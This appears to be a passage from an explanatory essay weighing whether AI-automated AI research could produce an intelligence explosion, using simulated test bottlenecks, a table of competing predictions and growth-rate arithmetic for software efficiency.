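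The time that tests take matters much more. In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect researcher needed 902 units of time when the tests were physical and only 9.4 when they were digital. Requiring approval for some steps also cut the better researcher's lead in the digital case from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

These limits follow largely from how Luuk set up the model. A real researcher might design a quicker test, run many tests at once or think of a hypothesis that nobody had listed. But AI research is close to his digital case, except that some tests are very slow, and this fits what the companies report. Claude can speed up a small training program 52-fold because it can test each change almost immediately, while a large training run takes months no matter who runs it.

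Most people still live much as they did a few years ago. This is weak evidence about what is happening inside AI companies, though some people see it as evidence against an intelligence explosion. *When AI builds itself* predicts that daily life will stay much the same for some time, even if AI begins to design its own successors. More intelligence can't reveal in a month what a drug does over decades, or bring forward an election. Unchanged daily life does count against the view that faster AI research will transform the rest of the world almost immediately.

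### What each side would predict

The argument from tools and the explosion argument make different predictions about these measures.

| Measure | Steady progress with tools | Explosion | So far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research that AI leads | Levels off well short of 100% | Approaches 100% | From under 1% to 26% in six months at Anthropic |
| Pace of AI progress | Steady, or a one-off rise | Keeps rising, even without more people or computers | 1.4 to 2 times as fast as before October 2025 |
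| Returns ratio for AI software | Can be anything while people do the essential work | Stays above 1 for many doublings | Probably near or above 1, but very uncertain |
| Bottlenecks | New ones hold up progress for years | Each gives way faster than the last | Moving from writing code to reviewing and testing |

The recent data fit neither prediction exactly. Progress has sped up noticeably, probably mainly because of AI, which is hard to reconcile with Chollet's view that better researchers would change little. But people still choose the goals, the supply of computers is still growing, and nobody has seen the pace rise repeatedly without more people or more computers. A one-off gain from a very good tool would produce much the same data at this stage. Engelbart's position in the growth equation is the closest match, because the human share keeps falling while people stay in charge of the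 thinking.

Even if the pace of progress doubled after full automation, that would not prove an explosion had begun. Suppose machines do all the research, their computing power triples every year, and *r* is only 0.75. With the same λ as before, software efficiency would eventually grow 27-fold a year, compared with sixfold in the estimate by Ho and colleagues. It would double about 1.8 times as often as in that estimate, and the pace would stay constant for as long as computing power kept tripling. If *r* were 1.5, the pace would keep rising.

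The difference would be much easier to see if the supply of computers stopped growing. Starting from a sixfold gain a year, the pace of fully automated research would double in a little over a year if *r* were 1.5, but halve in a little over two years if *r* were 0.75.
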